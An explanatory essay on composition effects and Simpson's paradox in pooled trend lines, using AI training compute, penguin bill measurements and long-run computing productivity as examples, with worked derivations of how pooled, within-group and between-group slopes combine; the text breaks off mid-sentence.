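# Composition effects when different kinds of system are pooled into one trend line

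## What one trend line through different kinds of system shows

A composition effect is the part of a trend, or of a change in an average, that comes from which things are in the data at each date rather than from changes in the things themselves. It can affect any single trend line drawn through several kinds of technology. Take training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier estimates of its doubling time that range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

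The estimates differ partly because the studies covered different years and partly because they included different models in their trend lines. The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time". AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that such data describe growth only for the best-resourced projects. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, looked at the largest training runs after 2018 and found less than one doubling in three years. Sevilla and colleagues gathered more than 100 milestone models, fitted a separate trend line to the largest, and argued that the earlier studies had too few data points and assumed a single trend.

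### Log plots and growth rates

Training compute is hard to plot on a linear axis. The lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted start near 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 and end near 8 × 10²³ in 2022, more than nineteen orders of magnitude higher (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). If the axis were 10 centimetres tall, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP would sit about an eighth of a millimetre above the bottom, and the first sixty years would look flat. A log plot gives every factor of ten the same height. It also turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, because multiplying by the same factor each year adds the same amount to the logarithm.

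A log-linear fit is a straight line through a plot of this kind. For a quantity *y* at time *t*, in years, the line is

log₁₀ *y* = *a* + *b t*

and the method of least squares picks the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. The slope *b* estimates a constant growth rate, in OOM a year. Since the distances are in logarithms, a model with ten times the line's compute pulls on it exactly as hard as a model with a tenth. The line therefore follows something like the typical system in the data, not the total and not the record. Every system counts once, however important or obscure it is, and the systems furthest from the middle date have the most leverage on the slope. So if the early points are mostly of one kind and the late points mostly of another, the gap between the two kinds feeds into *b* along with any real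 growth.

Papers report the same slope in three different units. A slope of *b* orders of magnitude (OOM) a year is equivalent to a growth factor of 10ᵇ a year, or a doubling time of 0.301/*b* years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures up to November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models (here, the top five) has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so the slope is about 0.7 OOM a year and the doubling time is 0.301/0.699 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI also gives the total growth as roughly 10,000-fold, or 4 OOM. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at this rate, so the two figures are consistent.

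| Trend | OOM a year | Growth factor a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 1.05 | 11.3 | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, top five language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 0.70 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| A quantity that doubles every year | 0.30 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 0.17 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| A quantity that doubles every two years | 0.15 | 1.41 | 2 years |

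Rounding a growth rate can substantially change the trend it implies. OpenAI describes its trend as roughly tenfold a year, but the less rounded doubling time of 3.43 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces, works out at 11.3-fold. Over six years, the two rates produce totals that differ by a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues give a slope of 0.3 OOM a year for large-scale models from 2016 to 2022, which implies doubling every twelve months, but they give a doubling time of 10.7 months for the same line because the slope is rounded to one digit. When a paper gives both a growth rate and a doubling time, it is safer to start from the doubling time.

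### Pooled, within-group and between-group slopes

Suppose somebody plots six systems, one a year from 2016 to 2021. The first three are of kind A and use 10²⁰, 10²⁰·³ and 10²⁰·⁶ FLOP. The last three are of kind B and use 10²², 10²²·³ and 10²²·⁶ FLOP, so both kinds grow at the same pace.

A within-group slope is the slope of a line through systems of one kind. Here both are 0.3 OOM a year, a doubling every twelve months. The between-group slope is the slope of a line through points that mark each group's average date and average log value. Those points are 20.3 in 2017 and 22.3 in 2020, so the slope is 0.67 OOM a year. With more than two groups, each point counts in proportion to the number of systems in its group. The pooled slope is the slope of one line through all six systems, and it is 0.58 OOM a year. That is a doubling every 6.2 months, about twice as fast as either kind of system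 grew.

The difference, 0.28 OOM a year, is the composition effect, which comes from B systems replacing A systems in the data. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the line is for. The switch may be the progress a forecaster wants to capture if B does the same job as A but better, whereas the 0.28 is an artefact if B is a different product plotted on the same chart.

A change in composition can also shift a simple average. Epoch AI tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. The figure was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Much of that rise came from a change in which chips people bought, but buyers still got more performance per dollar.

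Pooling can do three different things to a slope, and small changes to the made-up example produce all of them.

*The pooled slope lies between the group slopes.* Suppose A and B both have systems in the same three years, with A growing at 0.3 OOM a year and B at 0.6. The pooled slope is 0.45, however far apart the two kinds are in level, and it describes neither kind well. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar pattern in training compute from 2016 to 2022, which doubled every 6.7 months across all their models, every 5.9 months for regular-scale models and every 10.7 months for large-scale ones.

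*The pooled slope lies outside the range of the separate slopes.* In the original example, B comes later and higher, so the pooled slope is 0.58, well above the 0.3 that both kinds share.

*The pooled slope has the opposite sign.* Suppose B now starts later and lower, at 10¹⁸ FLOP, as might happen if the plot began to include small, cheap systems. Both kinds still grow at 0.3 OOM a year, but the pooled slope is −0.45 OOM a year, so the fitted line shows compute halving every eight months. Statisticians call this extreme case Simpson's paradox.

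The pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-group slopes and the between-group slope, so it can fall outside the range of the group slopes only when the between-group slope does too. If the groups have the same average date, the between-group part drops out and the pooled slope stays within that range. Simpson's paradox, in which the pooled line slopes the wrong way, gets most of the attention, but it tends to make people look again. A line that slopes the right way but is twice as steep as it should be is probably more dangerous for a forecaster, because it looks like a healthy trend.

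### Penguin bills

The reversal is easier to see in an example that doesn't involve technology or change over time. *Palmer Archipelago Penguins Data in the palmerpenguins R Package* (Horst, Hill and Gorman, 2022) presents body measurements of three penguin species, taken on islands off Antarctica between 2007 and 2009, and uses the birds' bills to illustrate Simpson's paradox. Most people would expect longer bills to be deeper, measured from top to bottom. *Statistical Models*, a chapter of teaching material from the University of Göttingen, calculates the slopes from the same data. The average bill lengths below are from *Linear model summary*, another teaching page. The average depths follow from the fitted lines, because a least-squares line always passes through the average point of its data.

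| Species | Birds | Average length (mm) | Average depth (mm) | Slope (mm of depth per mm of length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adélie | 151 | 38.8 | 18.3 | 0.179 |
| Chinstrap | 68 | 48.8 | 18.4 | 0.222 |
| Gentoo | 123 | 47.5 | 15.0 | 0.205 |
| All birds | 342 | 43.9 | 17.2 | −0.085 |

Within each species, as guessed, bills that are a millimetre longer are about a fifth of a millimetre deeper. A single line through all 342 birds has a negative slope, −0.085, because Adélies have short, deep bills and gentoos have long, shallow ones, so moving right across the plot mostly means moving from Adélies to gentoos. The line through the three species averages has a slope of about −0.20. In the University of Göttingen chapter, a model with one common slope and a separate starting level for each species gives a slope of +0.20. The pooled slope is a mix of these between-species and within-species slopes.

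The usual significance test cannot detect this problem, because it tests whether the slope is zero, not whether the birds belong on one line. The pooled slope is more than four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.00001, so chance is a poor explanation for it. If a penguin's species is unknown, a longer bill does suggest a shallower one, so the pooled line is not false. But it is useless for predicting how bill depth changes with bill length among Adélies, and Horst and colleagues call the regression without species ill-advised.

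### Where the idea comes from

A mixture of groups can show a correlation even when there is none inside any of the groups. Karl Pearson, Alice Lee and Leslie Bramley-Moore observed this in an 1899 paper on the inheritance of fertility in people and racehorses. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) describes how Pearson and Udny Yule worked out the main ways of interpreting a correlation, and how they dealt with cases where those interpretations failed.

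Yule described the same problem for tables of counts in 1903. One example is a medical treatment that has no effect. Of 100 men, 80 are treated, and 30% die with or without treatment. Of 100 women, 40 are treated, and 60% die with or without treatment. When the results for both sexes are pooled, 40% of treated patients die, against 52.5% of untreated patients. The treatment appears to save lives only because men make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

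Sociologists in 1950 often had figures for areas but not for individuals, so they used correlations between areas in place of correlations between individuals. Robinson's paper that year, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested this practice on the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. Across the nine census divisions, however, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born and the percentage of illiterates was −0.619, because immigrants had tended to settle where the native population was more literate. Across states, Robinson got −0.526, which Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues corrected to −0.46 in 2011 after finding errors in the state figures.

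Robinson also gave an equation relating the correlation across all individuals, the average correlation within areas, and the correlation between area averages. These correspond to the pooled, within-group and between-group slopes. The equation shows why merging small areas into larger ones usually strengthens the correlation between averages, even though the individuals are the same. A line fitted through group averages likewise depends partly on how finely the groups are divided.

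Simpson's paradox, which Colin Blyth named in 1972, takes its name from Edward Simpson, whose paper on the interpretation of contingency tables came out in 1951. Simpson's point was that the sensible answer is sometimes in the separate tables and sometimes in the combined one, depending on how the data came about, which one can't tell from the numbers alone. People often misread the paper as saying that one should always split the data.

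## Calculating the pooled slope from the groups

The pooled slope of a least-squares line is always exactly a weighted average of the within-group and between-group slopes. This result shows how much of a trend comes from the mix of systems, and what would have to change for that part to disappear.

### The weighted-average identity

Let *t* be a system's date and *y* the logarithm of its compute, its price or whatever else the chart shows. *T* and *Y* are the averages over all systems. Group *k* has *n*ₖ systems, with average date *T*ₖ and average log value *Y*ₖ. Least squares gives the pooled slope as a ratio of two sums over all systems:

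*b* = Σ(*t* − *T*)(*y* − *Y*) / Σ(*t* − *T*)²

The bottom of this fraction is the total squared spread in dates. A system's distance from the overall average date is its distance from its own group's average, plus the group's distance from the overall average:

*t* − *T* = (*t* − *T*ₖ) + (*T*ₖ − *T*)

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term, 2(*t* − *T*ₖ)(*T*ₖ − *T*). The cross terms add up to zero in every group, because *T*ₖ − *T* is the same for all its members and their distances from their own average cancel out. That leaves

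Σ(*t* − *T*)² = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *B*

where *W*ₖ is the squared spread of dates inside group *k*. *B* is the squared spread between groups, which is the sum of *n*ₖ(*T*ₖ − *T*)² over all the groups.

The top of the fraction splits in the same way. Group *k* contributes Σ(*t* − *T*ₖ)(*y* − *Y*ₖ), which equals *W*ₖ*b*ₖ, because the group's own slope *b*ₖ is that sum divided by *W*ₖ. The group averages contribute *Bm*, where *m* is the between-group slope. So

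*b* = (*W*₁*b*₁ + *W*₂*b*₂ + … + *Bm*) / (*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *B*)

Each slope's weight is its part's share of the total squared spread in dates. The weights are never negative and add up to one. They depend only on when the systems appeared, not on how much compute they used. Long records get a lot of weight. A group with one system a year for seven years has a squared spread of 28, while a group with one a year for fourteen years has 227.5, about eight times as much from twice as many systems.

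Economists usually credit this result to Yair Mundlak, who published it in 1978, and *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) does the same. That paper also points out that fitting a single slope assumes the within-group and between-group slopes are equal, and describes it as regrettable that researchers so rarely estimate the two separately. The version for correlations is older, and Robinson had already called it one of the basic equations of the analysis of covariance.

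The identity is often easier to use in a rearranged form, which *DIRECT* (2026), a paper on visual content analytics, gives:

pooled slope − within-group slope = between-group weight × (between-group slope − within-group slope)

If the groups have different slopes, "within-group slope" here means their average, weighted by squared spread. The right-hand side is the composition effect. Some textbooks use a similar term differently. *To center or not to center* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) follows the statisticians Raudenbush and Bryk in using "compositional effect" for the unweighted difference between the between-group and within-group slopes.

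The identity holds only if each group average is weighted by the group's number of systems. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) states the same requirement for a more complicated family of models. With two groups, weighting doesn't affect the between-group slope, because only one line passes through two points. With more groups, it can matter a little or a lot. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy across the nine census divisions was 0.946 with weighting and 0.944 without. For the Palmer penguins, counting all three species equally changes the between-species slope from −0.20 to −0.13.

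The penguin data also provide a check on the arithmetic. Differences within species make up about 29% of the squared spread in bill length, so the identity gives 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.71 × (−0.20), or about −0.085, which matches the pooled slope. Replacing −0.20 with the unweighted between-species slope of −0.13 would make the result less than half as steep.

These weights apply to ordinary least squares, and other methods combine the same two slopes in different proportions. Hamaker and Grasman simulated 100 people with 20 observations each, a within-person slope of 0.3 and a between-person slope of 1. The spread within people equaled the spread between them, so a pooled least-squares line would have a slope of about 0.65. They fitted a model that lets each person's level vary at random but has only one slope, and its estimates ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, depending on how noisy the data were. Raudenbush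 and Bryk call a slope of this kind "an uninterpretable blend", which is too harsh for ordinary least squares because the identity gives the exact weights.

### Two groups that grow at the same pace

Suppose a dataset has one small AI system a year from 2012 to 2018 and one large system a year from 2016 to 2022. Training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year in both groups, and a large system uses 2 OOM more than a small one from the same year. The small systems go from 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2012 to 10²¹ in 2018, and the large ones from 10²² in 2016 to 10²⁵ in 2022.

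| | Small systems | Large systems | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Average date | 2015 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Average log compute | 19.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Squared spread of dates around that average | 28 | 28 | 112 |
| Slope (OOM a year) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Inside each group, the dates lie 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 years from the group's average. The squares of those distances add up to 28, so the within-group spread for the two groups together is 56. Each of the 14 systems belongs to a group whose average date is two years from the overall average, so the between-group spread is 14 × 4, or 56. Because the two spreads are equal, each weight is one half.

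The group averages are four years and 4 OOM apart, so the between-group slope is 1.0 OOM a year. Growth accounts for 2 of those 4 OOM, and the difference in level between small and large systems accounts for the other 2. The pooled slope is the average of the within-group and between-group slopes, ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.0 = 0.75 OOM a year. At that rate, compute doubles every 4.8 months, compared with every 7.2 months within each group.

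The usual 95% confidence interval for the pooled slope runs from about 0.59 to 0.91, which excludes 0.5, the rate at which every system in the data is growing. The fit doesn't reveal this error, because the pooled line still accounts for 90% of the variance in log compute.

Extrapolated to 2027, the pooled line reaches 10²⁹ FLOP. If the large systems keep growing as before, they will reach 10²⁷·⁵ FLOP, so the pooled forecast is too high by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold.

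A check against recent data would probably not catch this in time. The pooled line starts 1.25 OOM below the large systems in 2016, gains 0.25 OOM on them every year, and meets them in 2021. A comparison with the newest systems that year would show perfect agreement, and in 2022 the line is still less than a factor of two too high. The gap keeps widening at the same rate and reaches a factor of 32 by 2027.

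The pooled slope of 0.75 comes from data with exactly one replacement, and it is too low as a long-run rate if new kinds of system keep arriving as the large ones did. Suppose the data grow to include a third kind, with one system a year from 2020 to 2026, again 2 OOM above the previous kind at the same date. The pooled slope rises to 0.86. Adding a fourth kind from 2024 to 2030 raises it to 0.92. With each new kind, more of the spread in dates lies between groups, so the pooled slope moves closer to the between-group slope of 1.0. In this example, the long-run rate is therefore 0.5 if the replacements stop and 1.0 if they continue at the same pace.

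### When the pooled slope turns negative

Replace the gap of 2 OOM with a gap of *d*, positive if the later group lies higher and negative if it lies lower. The between-group slope becomes 0.5 + *d*/4, because the averages are still four years apart. It still has a weight of one half, so

pooled slope = 0.5 + *d*/8

The ⅛ is the slope we get if we code each large system as 1 and each small system as 0, then fit a line to those values against time. It means that the share of large systems in the data rises by an average of 12.5 percentage points a year. The composition effect is the gap between the groups multiplied by the rate at which that share rises. This holds for any two groups with the same slope, however their dates overlap.

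| Gap *d* (OOM) | Between-group slope | Pooled slope | The pooled line shows compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | doubling every 4.8 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | doubling every 7.2 months |
| −2 | 0 | 0.25 | doubling every 14 months |
| −3 | −0.25 | 0.125 | doubling every 29 months |
| −4 | −0.5 | 0 | flat |
| −6 | −1.0 | −0.25 | halving every 14 months |

The pooled slope is negative only when the later group lies more than 4 OOM lower, so that its systems use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of earlier-type systems at the same date. That gap would be hard to miss, but a later group only 2 OOM lower is easier to overlook and already halves the apparent growth rate.

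Slow trends are much easier to reverse. If both groups grew by only 0.1 OOM a year, the pooled slope would be 0.1 + *d*/8, which is negative when the later group is more than 0.8 OOM (a factor of about six) lower. Gaps that large could realistically occur in anything that changes by a few percent or a few tens of percent a year.

For any number of groups, if the within-group slope is positive, the pooled slope is negative when

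between-group slope < −(*W*/*B*) × within-group slope

where *W* is the squared spread of dates inside all the groups together. It is not enough for the group averages to slope downwards. With a gap of −3, they fall by 0.25 OOM a year and the pooled line still rises. *Simpson's Paradox Visualiser*, an interactive plot, draws the pooled line and the line through the group averages next to the groups' own lines, and describes the group averages as the source of the reversal. That is right, but they also need enough weight to outvote the groups.

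A small table in *Multilevel Modeling for Psychologists* (2012), a handbook chapter, makes a convenient test. It has three groups of five points, and inside each group *y* rises by exactly one for every unit of *x*. The group averages of *y* fall from 33 to 31 to 28 as average *x* rises from 28 to 31 to 33. The squared deviations in *x* sum to 30 within groups and 63.3 between them, so any between-group slope below −0.47 makes the pooled slope negative. Here the between-group slope is −0.97 and the pooled slope is −0.34. In a second table in the chapter, *y* falls by one per unit of *x* inside each group while the group averages rise. Those groups are further apart, so the within-group slope gets only 12% of the weight, and the pooled slope is +0.70.

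When the two parts are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, they can cancel out. Snijders (2009), in *Introduction to Multilevel Analysis*, shows this with 260 employees in 31 work groups at a bank. Within groups, employees with more control over their jobs had fewer psychological health symptoms (correlation −0.19). Between groups the correlation was +0.31, so groups with higher average control had more symptoms. Across all employees it was −0.05, and anybody who saw only that number would conclude that job control hardly matters. Likewise, a flat trend line can mean that nothing is changing or that a changing mix is offsetting a rising trend.

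### A group that arrives late at another level

Composition effects can arise in a trend line for several reasons, and the right correction depends on the reason. In the example of the small and large systems, the effect arises because the large systems enter the data four years after the small ones and lie on a higher line.

The effect occurs only when the groups differ in both level and average date. If the large systems arrived in the same year as the small ones, the two groups would have the same average date and the effect would be zero. The effect doesn't grow steadily as the large systems arrive later. In the table, only the delay varies, with seven systems in each group and a gap of 2 OOM between the groups at the same date.

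| Delay (years) | Between-group weight | Between-group slope | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With a short delay, the line between the averages is very steep but has little weight. As the delay grows, the line gains weight, eventually most of it, but becomes less steep because the jump of 2 OOM is spread over more years. The effect is largest at a delay of four years, when the two weights are equal. It then declines slowly, so the pooled slope is still about a third too high at a delay of ten years, even though there is a three-year gap in the data between the two groups.

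### Groups with different slopes

When groups have the same average date but grow at different rates, the pooled slope is a weighted average of their own slopes, and it can still mislead. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) derives the weights for a general version of this case, in which a group gets more weight when the explanatory variable varies more within it. For a trend line that variable is the date, so the groups with the longest records get the most weight.

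In a simple example, a slow kind of system grows 0.3 OOM a year and has one system a year from 2009 to 2021, while a fast kind grows 0.7 OOM a year and has one system a year from 2012 to 2018. Both have an average date of 2015, so the pooled slope weights each kind's slope by the sum of its systems' squared distances from 2015, in years. These sums are 182 for the slow kind and 28 for the fast kind, which gives a pooled slope of 0.35 OOM a year. A plain average of the two slopes is 0.5, and weighting by number of systems gives 0.44. The pooled line falls another 0.35 OOM behind the fast kind every year. This is a problem for forecasters because the fastest-growing kind usually matters most for the future, and the total of several growing kinds eventually follows the fastest.

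The average can change even when no group's behaviour changes. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) gives an example with correlations. Two groups of equal weight and equal spread have correlations of 0 and 1, and the correlation pooled within groups is ½. Doubling the spread of both variables in the second group raises the pooled correlation to ⅘, although each group's own correlation stays the same. Slopes behave the same way. If a researcher finds older records for one kind of system and extends its history from seven years to fourteen, the pooled slope moves towards that kind's slope, even if the new points lie exactly on its old line.

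Groups often differ in both slope and dates. The distance between them then changes from year to year, so there is no single gap *d* to multiply by a change in mix. The full identity still works, but it requires each group's slope, squared spread and averages, which take a few minutes to calculate in a spreadsheet. One also needs a way to test whether the slopes really differ.

### Changing sampling density

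Changes in a dataset's coverage can alter the pooled slope even when both kinds of system exist throughout the period and grow at the same rate. Suppose a database has ten systems for each year from 2018 to 2022. Both kinds grow 0.5 OOM a year, and the large systems are 2 OOM above the small ones. If the number of large systems rises by one a year, from two to six, their share rises by 10 percentage points a year. This adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the slope, so the pooled slope is 0.7 OOM a year, an apparent doubling time of five months. If the number of large systems instead falls from six to two, the pooled slope is 0.3 OOM a year, an apparent doubling time of twelve months.

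A change in mix is harder to notice than the late arrival of a group, because no new kind of system appears on the chart and both groups have points across all the years. The change may be real, if companies did start to build more large systems. It may also come from how people maintain the database. They might lower their threshold for inclusion, rely on press coverage that favours big projects, or run out of time to add small ones. The slope is the same in either case, so one has to find out how the data were collected to tell which explanation is right.

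A change in the number of systems does not by itself distort the pooled slope. If the number of systems in the database doubles every year but the proportion of large systems stays the same, the pooled slope stays at exactly 0.5.

Uneven coverage can change the pooled slope even if it stays the same over time. Suppose that in the original example, with small systems from 2012 to 2018 and large ones from 2016 to 2022, somebody records three large systems a year instead of one. The overall average date moves to 2018, the between-group weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and the pooled slope falls from 0.75 to 0.71, a modest difference that comes entirely from record-keeping.

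### When pooling is harmless, and what more data can do

Pooling gives the right growth rate when all groups have the same slope and the same average date. The between-group weight is then zero, so the pooled slope equals the slope the groups share. The groups don't need to cover the same years. One group could have systems only in 2012 and 2022 and another only in 2017.

Pooling is also harmless when the groups all lie on the same line, whatever their dates (*d* = 0 in the example). *DIRECT* gives both conditions, either no spread between groups or a between-group slope equal to the within-group slope, and adds that real data of the kind it studies typically violate both. If the groups' own slopes differ, the pooled slope is still an average that may fit none of them, even when one of these conditions is met.

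A pooled line can have the correct slope and still give wrong forecasts. If the small and large systems had the same average date, the pooled line would rise by the correct 0.5 OOM a year, but it would run halfway between the two groups, a factor of ten too high for the small systems and a factor of ten too low for the large ones.

Groups rarely have exactly the same average date. Even if systems are assigned to groups at random, the averages will differ a little by chance. According to Snijders, when a variable has no real group differences, the variance of the averages of groups of *n* is the ordinary variance divided by *n*. With seven systems in each group, that is a seventh of the ordinary variance, which is not negligible. But randomly assigned groups tend to lie on the same line, so the composition effect will usually be small.

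Collecting more data with the same mix of systems does not remove a composition effect. Suppose the dataset had ten copies of each system in the original example. All the squared spreads would be ten times as large, but the weights would still be one half each and the pooled slope would still be 0.75. The confidence interval would narrow from 0.59–0.91 to about 0.71–0.79. A larger sample reduces the error from having seen too few systems, but the composition effect comes from which systems appear at which dates, and a larger sample with the same mix keeps the same pattern.

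Following both kinds of system for longer helps. If each group in the example had fourteen years of data instead of seven, with the small systems running to 2025 and the large ones to 2029, the between-group weight would fall from 50% to 20% and the pooled slope to 0.60. This is because the spread inside a group grows roughly with the cube of the number of years it covers, while the spread between the groups grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But a technology losing out to a newer one often stops producing new data points, so the old group's record may end when a few more years of data would be most useful.

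## Deciding which systems the forecast is about

Whether to remove a composition effect depends on what is being forecast. It is safest to name the quantity first, with its unit and date, and then identify which systems determine it. "AI training compute in 2028" is too vague because it could mean the compute used in the largest training run that year, the compute used for the typical published model, the total over all models, or the number of models above some level of compute. These can all grow at different rates.

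| Question | Systems that determine the answer | What to fit |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute will next year's largest training run use? | The few largest runs at each date | A trend through those runs only |
| How much compute will a typical published model use next year? | All published models, in next year's mix | A pooled trend if the mix will keep changing as before, otherwise group trends weighted by the expected mix |
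| How much performance will a dollar of AI chips buy? | The chips people buy, in proportion to spending | An average weighted by dollars |
| How many models will pass a legal threshold? | Every model the law covers, large or small | The number of models at each level of compute |
| What will a calculation cost in thirty years? | Anything that can calculate, including machines nobody has invented yet | A trend through successive records |

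Pooling a hundred small academic models with the few largest training runs would distort a forecast of the largest run, because the small models would dominate the trend line. A forecast of the typical published model should include them.

Lindley and Novick's *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981) describes inference as a step from a sample to a new individual. The step is safe if the new individual is exchangeable with the sample, which roughly means that nothing we know in advance sets it apart. But we often know of a difference. For example, next year's largest training run will almost certainly come from a company with a very large budget, so it is not exchangeable with a university's models, and a forecaster should base its forecast on the subpopulation it belongs to.

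### Why the same numbers can need opposite answers

One can't identify the right population from the data alone. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why using medical treatments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox* gives a numerical example. Among men, about 61% of treated patients recover, compared with 57% of untreated patients. Among women, 44% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of untreated patients. When men and women are combined, the difference disappears. Treatment can't change a patient's sex, so if it helps men and helps women, it also helps a patient whose sex the doctor doesn't know. The combined table hides this benefit because women, who recover less often, make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

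The same numbers could instead describe patients grouped by whether their blood pressure was normal or high after treatment. A larger share of treated than untreated patients is in the high-pressure group. If nothing else influenced who got the drug, the drug raises blood pressure, and this harm cancels its other benefits. The combined table is then the right one to use, and the drug has no net effect.

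Under Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. This condition separates the two cases, because the drug can change how many patients have high blood pressure but not how many are men.

In a trend line, the date takes the place of the treatment, and the kind of system takes the place of sex or blood pressure. The relative sizes of the groups change with the date, so the theorem's condition fails and the pooled slope can differ from the slope inside every group. If the data are a complete record, the pooled slope correctly describes how the typical system changed, and the within-group slope correctly describes how systems of a given kind changed. If the mix changed only because of how people kept the database, only the within-group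 slope describes the technology.

A forecaster also has to ask whether the mix will keep changing as it has, which it can't do indefinitely. In the earlier example of a database with ten systems a year, the share of large systems rose from 20% in 2018 to 60% in 2022, which added 0.2 OOM a year to the slope. At that pace the share reaches 100% in 2026. After that, unless a third kind of system appears, the composition effect is zero and growth falls from 0.7 OOM a year to 0.5.

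Splitting the data more finely is not automatically safer. Pearl describes a possible study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Within every age group, smokers get lower grades, but when the age groups are further divided by parents' income, smokers get higher grades again. A forecaster who keeps dividing systems into smaller groups can likewise keep getting new slopes, and needs a reason from outside the data to choose one.

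### When the changing mix is the progress

Most people who buy computing power don't care whether it comes from vacuum tubes or transistors. For them, the switch is part of the progress, so a forecast of that progress should include it. Some researchers therefore measure performance of a function, such as calculations per second or per dollar, and plot every technology that performs that function on one line.

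*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) pools 253 computing devices into one trend line. The study covers manual calculation, mechanical machines, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. One unit of computer power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80, so a clerk working by hand can be placed on the same line as the machines. Nordhaus cites a 1909 report by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk needed nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. Depending on the standard used, performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual computing, a gain that no single kind of machine could have produced.

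Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee built similar series in 2006 for storing, transmitting and processing information. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues explain in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) that the method keeps only the data points that set a record at the time. This produces an upper envelope, a line that follows the best performance available at each date. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. Keeping only records avoids one problem with pooling all systems, because an influx of small, cheap machines sets no records and so can't lower the line.

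An envelope can keep rising after each technology on it has levelled off. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's blog post, makes the strongest version of this claim. It argues that any one technology follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again, while a general capability such as computation tends to grow exponentially across a series of S-curves.

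Good evidence supports a weaker version of this. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) extended their method to energy, using more than a century of data, and found no sudden jumps in capability even when one technology displaced another on a large scale. They had found the same for information technology. If a successor takes over at about the level its predecessor has reached, and then improves at a similar pace, all the systems lie near one line and pooling them distorts the trend little. But systems with the same function don't always improve at a similar pace. Progress was 19–37% a year in information technology and 3–13% in energy, and the energy rates varied substantially even among technologies with the same function.

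A forecaster who looks at only one technology can also see a ceiling that isn't there. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) fitted an S-curve to the data behind Gordon Moore's original 1965 prediction about computer chips. The fitted ceiling was below 10⁴, but by 2008 the industry had reached about 10⁹. Magee also argues that Moore's prediction continued a trend in computing that was already about fifty years old. This is a strong argument against declaring a technology finished too early, but weaker evidence that a successor always arrives, because the chips that exceeded the ceiling were still integrated circuits.

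The long trends are less steady than a straight line suggests. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft of the computing study, gives average growth of 30–35% a year since 1900, but a gain of perhaps only tenfold, or 2.3% a year, in the century before World War II. To produce that average, growth after 1945 must have been at least 55% a year, so the average describes neither period. Nagy and colleagues tested six of Koh and Magee's series and rejected a constant growth rate for all of them, because progress had sped up.

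That doesn't mean one should simply cut the line at the war. Nagy and colleagues repeat the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing segments after the fact. They also point out that a model that allows two trends doesn't rule out a third.

### The rate at which successors arrive

An envelope continues only if new kinds of system arrive to extend it. Anyone who extrapolates a pooled line is therefore also forecasting how quickly new kinds of system will succeed old ones, usually without saying so.

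Suppose each technology improves a thousandfold and then stops, and a successor takes over every ten years. The record rises by 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) a decade, or 0.3 OOM a year, even though every technology eventually stalls. Someone who studied only the current technology near the end of its life would forecast almost no growth and be badly wrong. But if the next successor is five years late, the record stays flat for those five years and the pooled forecast ends up 1.5 OOM, or about 32-fold, too high. It stays that far off even if later successors arrive at the usual ten-year intervals.

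For kinds of system that don't level off, like the small and large systems in the earlier example, the long-run slope is

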